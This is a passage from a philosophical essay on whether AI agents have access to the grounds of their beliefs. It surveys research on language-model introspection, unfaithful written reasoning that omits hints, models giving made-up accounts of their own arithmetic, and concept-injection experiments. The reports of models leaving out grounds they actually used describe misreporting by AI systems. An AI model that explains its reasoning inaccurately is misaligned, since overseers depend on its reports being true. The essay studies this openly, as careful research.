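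Such a system comes close to giving a program access to all its grounds. The program's beliefs are also almost certainly based on the recorded reasons, because it accepts a belief only while the record supports it. But the system doesn't check whether the reasons are good. If the reasoning program supplied the sender's name as a complete justification for rejecting the invoice, the system would mark the rejection as "in". The second list also doesn't cover every possible overrider. The fact that Apex used to be Hartley Supplies will have no effect unless the program connects it with the exemption and records the result.

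Researchers have recently adapted the idea for language-model agents. *PACMI* (2026) describes a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language, in which a language model has to infer how new evidence bears on old memories. In its tests, the links showing which memories depended on which came from human-supplied or other prior annotations. Inferring those links from the text of the memories is left for future work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that agents keep the source, version and reason for each claim, and any checks still to be done.

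Keeping such records can save effort. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) reports that writing down what each verdict rests on made an agent nearly as safe as checking everything did, with 37 per cent fewer verification calls in the main setting. It adds that this holds only as far as the writer records those reasons. If the invoice agent writes its own record and can't detect the influence of the sender's name, it will list the policy and leave out the name. The record would then omit one of the grounds even if every statement in it were true.

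A record can also make a claim look better supported than it is. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that common agent designs erase the distinction between what a system has observed and what it has generated. Suppose the agent asks another program whether the policy is still in force, and that program uses a language model to guess that it is. The agent may record the reply as the result of a check. The record would correctly identify where the claim came from, but passing a guess through another program does not make it better supported.

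### Accessible to whom?

Alston's own access condition is hard to apply to an artificial agent, because it requires a ground to be of a sort that is "typically accessible to normal human subjects". Taken literally, this would test the agent's grounds by what people can find in their own minds, rather than by what the agent can find. The wording of the policy would probably pass, since people can usually report what they have just read, but a pattern of activations would fail, since people can't introspect the firing of their neurons.

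One could instead ask what is typically accessible to language models. The agent's justification would then depend on what other companies' models can access. If most new models could report their activations accurately, activations would become acceptable grounds even for an old agent that couldn't report its own.

Comparing an agent only with copies of the same model in the same harness avoids this result. But such copies are so similar that if one can't detect the influence of a name, the others probably can't either. There would then be few of the exceptions Alston wanted to allow, so his condition would require little more than that each agent have access to its own grounds.

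Alston traced the access requirement to the practice of challenging beliefs, and someone other than the agent can answer such a challenge. If Apex complains about the rejection, an auditor can run the agent again with a different name on the invoice and cite the result, even if the agent has found nothing by reflection. Similarly, *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) criticises an internalist conception of epistemic legitimacy and asks instead what task people have delegated to a system and under what constraints the system performs it. For the company's purposes, it may be enough that its staff can find out why the agent rejects invoices.

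### Whether reading a log is reflection

An access internalist who requires the agent to find its own grounds must decide whether the agent may consult a log of its earlier steps. If reading the log is like remembering, it is a form of reflection. If it is like reading a letter from someone else, it is observation, and what the agent learns from it isn't accessible in the internalist's sense.

Carter and Palermos, in *Active Externalism and Epistemic Internalism*, discuss a similar question about people. Their main example is Otto, whom the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers introduced in 1998. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for him what biological memory does for other people, and so is part of his mind. Clark's criteria for counting an object as part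 of someone's mind are that it is reliably available and typically used, that the person more or less automatically accepts what it contains, and that the information is easy to get at when needed.

Carter and Palermos compare Otto with a man who has only just started using a notebook. Both have written down that they have a doctor's appointment at noon, and neither has looked it up yet. One might argue that this case makes access internalism incompatible with the claim that Otto's memory extends to his notebook:

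1. Before they look, both men can find out the same things by reflection alone.
2. If Otto's memory extends to his notebook, he has more justification than the other man for believing that the appointment is at noon.
3. According to access internalism, people who can find the same things by reflection have the same justification.
4. So if Otto's memory extends to his notebook, access internalism is false.

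Carter and Palermos reject the first step. They say introspection means looking within one's own cognitive system, so if the notebook is part of Otto's system, reading it is a kind of introspection, even though he uses his eyes. They also doubt the second step, because it is unclear what kind of justification Otto has that the other man lacks. They conclude that internalism doesn't require justifiers to be inside the body, though they admit the resulting versions of internalism are peculiar.

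If this is right, the invoice agent could consult some logs by reflection. A log that the harness adds to the context at every step, and that the model relies on without question, meets Clark's criteria, while an archive that only auditors open does not. But engineers might sensibly make the agent check its log for tampering before trusting it. The agent would then no longer accept the log automatically, so the second criterion has the awkward consequence that a careful agent has less access to its grounds by reflection than a credulous one.

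Many internalists would reject the comparison with Otto because they mean a special kind of access to one's own reasons. Anybody with permission can read the agent's log, just as anybody can read Otto's notebook. But engineers can also read the agent's context and written reasoning, so this objection would exclude those from what the agent has special access to. Only the activations would be left, and engineers can measure those too. An internalist could reply that access is special because of how the subject gets the information, not because others can't get it.

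That reply requires an account of introspection that applies to machines. In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova discusses what she calls the "lightweight account". On this account, all that introspection takes is for a system to have representations of its mental states that it can use in deciding how to behave. An agent that used an accurate log of its own states to decide what to do next would seem to qualify. Zakharova argues that this account leaves out what is essential to genuine introspection. If so, an agent might correctly report from its log that it rejected the invoice because of the missing number, but have learned this only by observation.

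## Whether people and language models can report what their answers rest on

People, too, may learn some of their own reasons through something closer to observation than to introspection. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a survey in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to what causes their judgements and instead guess at a plausible cause, as an onlooker would.

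*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites this work as evidence that people often confabulate, meaning that they sincerely give made-up explanations of their own behaviour. The paper takes this as a reason for caution about what language models report too.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, objected that the shoppers may not have been responding to position. Shoppers probably looked at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the best so far, she will end up with the last of four identical pairs. Her reason is how the pairs compare, and their position only determines the order in which she compares them. So she may be right to deny that she chose by position.

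Alston's definition of a ground supports this objection, because it includes only what the shopper took account of. If she said her pair had the finest weave, she was wrong about the stockings, but she may have been right about her ground if the weave looked finest to her. Shoppers may still not have known their grounds, but an experimenter has to establish what someone's ground was before concluding that she missed it. The same is true of experiments on language models.

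A self-report may give access to the reasoner's present state, to the ground of its answer, or to how good that ground is. The stocking survey concerned the grounds of people's answers.

### Planted hints and school arithmetic

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar test on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, its written reasoning often didn't mention using the hint.

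Another result makes such omissions harder to interpret. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent.

A model that mentions nearly every harmful hint can evidently find hints in its context and write about them, so an inability to find helpful hints is unlikely to explain why it leaves them out. It may not have needed the help, or its training may have given it no tendency to mention help. These figures measure how often a model discloses a hint, and it may have access to more than it discloses. Mentioning a hint doesn't prove access to a ground either, because the hint may have made no difference to the answer.

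Researchers can also test whether a model's answer rests on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then seeing whether the answer changes. If the model reaches the same answer whatever they do to its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on it. *Lie to Me* reports that the results of such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models varied with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So no single answer to whether a given model's written reasoning contains its grounds will hold in every case. The paper also reports that reasoning can appear faithful and still leave out key factors, as the invoice agent's would if it cited the policy and not the sender's name.

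Anthropic's researchers found another mismatch when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One part of the computation estimated the sum, while another calculated its last digit, 5. Combining these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Lindsey (2026) cites the study in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to show that models can fail to describe their own calculations accurately.

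Whether the model left out a ground depends on whether its intermediate steps count as grounds. If its only ground was the question, the two computations are part of the mechanism that responded to the question, and access internalists don't require access to mechanisms. A person who has practised mental arithmetic for years may be no better at describing her own mechanism. But the conclusion that the sum ends in 5 looks like an intermediate result that the model used to reach its answer. If such results are grounds, the model left out grounds it had used and reported carrying a 1, which it had not done. The finding applies to sums done without written working. A model that writes out the carrying and then uses what it has written would be right to say that it carried a 1.

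### Reporting preferences learned from examples

An experimenter has a better idea of what a model's choices rest on after training a preference into it. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues did this in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each choosing between things of one kind, such as refrigerators, that differed in five features. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature, which set how much the character liked or disliked having more of that feature. They trained the models on choices that followed from the weights but never showed the models the weights.

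Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method with openly available models. A character's score for an object *x* is

U(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the weight of a feature, *x*ᵢ is how much of it the object has, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. For example, suppose that washing machines make between 40 and 80 decibels of noise and cost between £200 and £800, and that Gregor Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40. Leaving out the other three features, a £500 machine at 50 decibels scores (−100 × 10/40) + (−40 × 300/600) = −45. A £300 machine at 70 decibels scores (−100 × 30/40) + (−40 × 100/600), or about −82. So he prefers the quieter machine.

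After training, the researchers work out from a model's choices how much weight it gives each feature. They then ask the model for these weights in a separate conversation, where it can't look back at its choices. Finally, they calculate the correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from its choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

In Plunkett's study, as Singh and colleagues report it, the correlations were 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense, because the weights were random and models without the training gave reports that were almost unrelated to them (0.10 and −0.01). When the researchers also trained the models on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for kinds of choice that those examples hadn't covered. The models also became better at reporting preferences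 that nobody had trained into them.

Atkinson and colleagues compared two stages in the training of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. At the earlier stage, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but only about 0.25 with its own reports of those weights. At the later stage, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though the researchers had never trained it to report anything. Smaller models in the same family learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report the weights accurately.

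Suppose the model has beliefs about what Gregor Samsa would prefer. At the earlier stage it resembles Nour, who responds to cues at the dinner party that she can't identify. An access internalist who requires the model to be able to tell how it weighed the features would say these beliefs became justified only at the later stage. A reliabilist would say they were nearly as well justified at the earlier one. I find it hard to believe that the ability to answer a different question, in a different conversation, makes such a large difference to whether the choices were justified. But this ability is separate from choosing well, since the model chose well long before it could tell how it weighed the features.

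An accurate report could still come from a process other than the one it describes. Training might have stored a fact about Gregor Samsa, such as that he hates noise, separately from the mechanism that makes his choices. Atkinson and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much each part of the training's effect on the model contributed to choosing and to reporting. They made 32 pairs of models, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. A score of 1 would mean that choosing and reporting drew on the parts in the same pattern. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08.

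They also tested the models on one task with only the parts that mattered most for the other task switched on. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the training's effect, which is evidence that their choices and reports had a common cause. However, an overlap of 0.34 is far from complete, and the two groups' score ranges overlapped, so the measure can't show that a particular model that looks inaccurate is inaccurate. The researchers point out that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but don't come from the process that produced its choices.

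These studies come closest to showing that reasoners have access to their grounds, but the access is to a general fact about those grounds. Someone who knows that she dislikes noise doesn't automatically know that noise was why she rejected one particular machine. The preferences were also very simple, with five features and a fixed weight for each, and most reasons for a decision don't have that form.

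### Noticing an injected concept

To test access to present states, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, changed a model's activations and asked whether it noticed. He counts a report about an internal state as showing "introspective awareness" only if it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report must be true.
- Grounding: the report must causally depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
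- Internality: this influence must not run through text the model has already produced.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, and not merely turn the state into words.

The fourth criterion excludes some reports that meet the other three. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks the model what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and then add "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true and the state caused it, but the model need not have registered anything about itself before producing the word.

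Lindsey avoids this in his main experiment by asking a yes-or-no question. To find an activation pattern for a concept such as bread, he records the model's activations when someone asks it about bread and subtracts the average for other words. He then tells the model that researchers may inject thoughts into it, adds the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asks whether it detects an injected thought. To succeed, the model must say yes before mentioning the concept and then name the concept correctly.

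Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers among the nine Claude models tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when concepts were injected at the best strength and layer (one of the successive stages at which a model processes its input). In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions it would normally answer with no, so they weren't simply making it agreeable.

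A yes from this model is much more informative than a no. Suppose researchers inject a concept in 100 trials and inject nothing in another 100. At these rates, the model will succeed on about 20 of the injected trials. If it answers no on the other 80 and on all 100 trials without an injection, about 80 of its 180 denials will be wrong. In one failure, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then remarked that the ocean remained calm, so the concept was affecting what it wrote even though it had denied that the concept was there.

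Success also depended on how Lindsey put the question. When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injected concept. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each test, and injection creates a situation that did not occur in the models' training. Later models may also differ from Anthropic's 2025 models, and Lindsey thinks the ability may grow as models improve.

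A different experiment came closer to ordinary self-explanation. Lindsey gave models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say "bread", it usually said no. It was more likely to say yes if he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the answer. Injecting the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. So the model's report depended partly on its activations before it answered, as a report of an earlier intention should.

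The model accepted the word and then generated a made-up explanation for having thought of bread. Its answer was based on a real trace of the earlier state but was wrong about where that state came from.

Some states affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model carrying an activation pattern associated with pain. The pattern changed what the model did, and researchers could detect it where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than comparable controls did, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

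Models may be able to put only some of their representations into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) investigates which ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites it as characterising what a model can verbalise at all. In psychology, a global workspace is a store whose contents are available to many mental processes at once, including speech. If a model has something similar, an access internalist could say that only its contents can justify the model's answers. But a model could verbalise a representation without being able to tell that an answer was based on it.

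### Introspection or a response to anything unusual

Singh and colleagues object that Lindsey's test doesn't distinguish detecting an injection from detecting that something is odd. In his trials, the model's state was unusual whenever he had injected something, and only then. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept.

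Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and some correct detections, but they also reported injected thoughts when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. Other wordings of the task gave consistent results. The researchers don't conclude that these models lack introspective abilities, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell injected thoughts from manipulated text.

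Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a related limitation in large open models. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the injected concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed less text to detect an injection than to name the concept correctly. Lederman and Mahowald still call this introspection and argue that leading theories in philosophy and psychology allow for it.

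Zou and colleagues, who defend a similar reading, made the task harder. Their prompt lists ten words, and they either inject a concept at one of them or change nothing. The model must name the position or answer "none". They score only the first thing it produces, so it can't infer the answer from its own earlier output. Across several ways of labelling the positions, three open models named the right position in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials, whereas guessing among the ten would give 10 per cent. But accuracy varied widely. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13 per cent of the trials without an injection.

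The researchers then examined how attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, contributed to the answer. Changing the output of a group of 32 heads altered whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which position it named. In one test, the researchers replaced the larger group's outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the later heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the later heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the larger group's position in 3 to 5 per cent. Resetting the larger group could also suppress reports, even when the later heads still carried the location.

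From this division of labour, they argue that something inside the models regulates whether information about an injection gets into a report, and that the models don't simply translate the injection into a position. They also deny that one has to choose between introspection and anomaly detection. By Lindsey's criteria, they say, noticing a change inside oneself is introspective access if the report depends on the change, does so internally, and isn't a direct translation of it. Detecting an anomaly could be the first step in such access.

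The researchers also tested whether the models respond to any large disturbance. When they added random patterns of the same size, every model gave the correct position in less than 7 per cent of trials and made no more reports than when nothing was changed. This is evidence against a detector that responds to every kind of disturbance, but the comparison is uneven because the researchers had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials and had not selected the random patterns. A detector sensitive only to some kinds of anomaly would also explain the result.

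In two of the three models, Zou and colleagues also injected the concepts at the first layer, close to the input, so the models might just have been reading a strange word. They checked this by replacing words in the list with the concept words themselves. Accuracy stayed low, at no more than about 11 per cent, so the injections weren't equivalent to ordinary changes of wording. However, their test didn't include prompts like those Singh and colleagues used to make models report injections that hadn't occurred.

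Their disagreement is partly about what introspection requires. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents something about its own states. They describe a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number is too high. The rule might be right every time without representing an alteration as an alteration, just as a thermostat's metal strip bends with the temperature without representing it. They suggest looking for a representation that applies to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence.

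An access internalist could accept a weaker standard, on which a reliable internal response to a state is enough for access to it. Even then, a model that detected a state without identifying it would have very little access to its grounds, because knowing that something is influencing an answer doesn't help one judge the answer unless one knows what the influence is. Ordinary grounds also aren't anomalies. When a policy leads an agent to reject an invoice, the resulting activations are presumably what one would expect after reading the policy, so there is no reason to expect a mechanism that detects unexpected states to pick them out.

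*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that the same components that detect anomalies also help report signals that arise in the model itself. If so, findings from experiments with injected concepts may apply beyond injected concepts. But these signals are low-level and very different from the reasons for a decision. Researchers chose them because the reports were easy to check, and the models reported them after training.

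### Whether a model knows itself better than an outsider could

Access internalists usually require a reasoner to have a way of finding its own reasons that is unavailable to others. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. You can feel that you are hungry, while other people have to infer it from what you say and do. If a model's reports about itself are no better than an outsider could manage from the same text, they give no evidence of privileged access.

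In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict their own responses to hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained to predict that behaviour. The researchers took this as evidence of privileged access.

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald replied in 2025 that models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. They tested models' judgements about language and found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would explain. Suppose an identical twin who has lived with you all your life can guess what you will order at a restaurant as well as you can. Your correct guesses then don't show that you have a special way of knowing. They also don't show that you lack one, since you and your twin might both succeed by imagining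 reading the menu and noticing what appeals.

Binder's models might have done something similar, working out what response they would give and then reading off the feature that the question asked about. Singh and colleagues accept that this involves privileged access, because an outsider can't recover the simulated response from the prompt, but they deny that it requires the model to represent its own states. On the philosophical view they call transparency, people also find out whether they believe something without looking inward, by considering whether it is true. An internalist who takes this view shouldn't dismiss simulation for that reason. But a model that simulates an answer learns what it would say, not what that answer would rest on.

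Another 2025 study by Song, with Harvey Lederman, Hu and Mahowald, concerns temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a model's reports of high or low temperature followed the style of the text it had produced, whatever the actual setting. Another model given the same text was just as accurate, so a model that reports its temperature correctly may only seem to introspect. Song and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any method that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation.

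Singh and colleagues found similar shortcuts in experiments where models predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only how the model first encodes the input words did as well as the model, so success at the task does not by itself show that a model has access to its activations. In one study, researchers labelled cases by how strongly a model held to a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama-3-70B predicted the labels for its learned facts correctly 46 per cent of the time, and Gemma-3-27B 48 per cent. Classifiers that saw only two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 50 and 57 per cent respectively. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common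 label.

These controls show that the earlier experiments didn't establish privileged access, but the models may still have it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that only the temperature study compared a model with an independent observer of its visible output.

A model trained to describe its own internal features explains them better than other models can, which looks like self-access. Singh and colleagues attribute this advantage to architecture, since a model already computes with its own representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. In their view, the advantage doesn't imply a distinct kind of processing and so isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

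I think an access internalist should resist part of this explanation. A person's special access to their own headache presumably also depends on how they are built, since their nervous system connects to their own speech and not to anyone else's. An architectural cause doesn't make access less special. But if the advantage comes only from training a model to describe its features, it is evidence about what the model can learn to do, and doesn't show that the model could already find its grounds by reflection.

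*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, so evidence that a model has access for one task can't settle whether it has access for another.

### Judging whether an answer is likely to be right

None of these experiments tests access to the adequacy of a ground. The closest evidence concerns whether models can estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. Lindsey describes work in which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models assign reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to their answers when the options are suitably formatted. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers to which it assigns an 80 per cent probability are correct. Kadavath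 and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer, and other researchers trained GPT-3 to express well-calibrated confidence in words.

An accurate estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be true is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on that answer, and it is part of what someone who demands access to adequacy wants. But a model can give such an estimate without knowing what makes the answer likely. Suppose it has read many accurate articles about France and few about Chad. It might express more confidence in its answers about France merely because the name is familiar. Its confidence could still be well calibrated, even if it couldn't identify the grounds of any particular answer.

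Lindsey reports that, in one case, a language model appeared to use one mechanism to decide whether it knew about a person or thing and a separate one to retrieve the facts. People's judgements about their own memories can show a similar separation. Singh and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Asher Koriat showing that these judgements can depend on cues such as familiarity, without access to the memory itself.

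A confidence report also has to be an adequate ground. If a hospital starts using a model on a new group of patients, the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence may be right only half the time, and the model may be unable to discover this by reflection. An internalist who requires a subject to be justified in trusting its ground would therefore require not only calibration but also that the model have some reason to think its confidence is a good guide in the present case.

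### Which self-reports amount to access

A model's report often gives access to the text in its context. Claude models could copy out a sentence correctly even while reporting a different concept that Lindsey had injected into their activations. But the evidence doesn't support treating a model's report as access to the role the text played in its answer. A model may not mention a hint that changed its answer, and quoting a text correctly doesn't show that the answer was based on it.

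The case for treating a model's reports as access to a ground's role is strongest when the reports describe stable preferences and someone has compared them with the model's choices. After long training, Qwen3-32B's reports matched its choices well, and Atkinson and colleagues found signs that the two had a common cause. Consistent choices alone don't show access, since the same model chose consistently when its reports were poor. Even an accurate report of how much a feature generally counts doesn't show whether that feature decided a particular case.

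Language models probably have access to their present states in a few cases where they report injected concepts. An internalist who counts trained abilities can also treat as accessible some of the states that researchers have taught models to name. But the evidence doesn't justify concluding that a state had no influence just because a model denies it or doesn't mention it.

The evidence suggests that models lack access to the steps of a calculation done without written working, at least in the case of the model that described school arithmetic. For subtle influences, such as a sender's name on an invoice, a model's explanation does not establish access without an independent test. The same is true of people's explanations of which cues they use to recognise a face. A well-calibrated model can sometimes report how likely its answer is to be right, but these experiments give no reason to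 think it can tell by reflection whether the ground it used was good.
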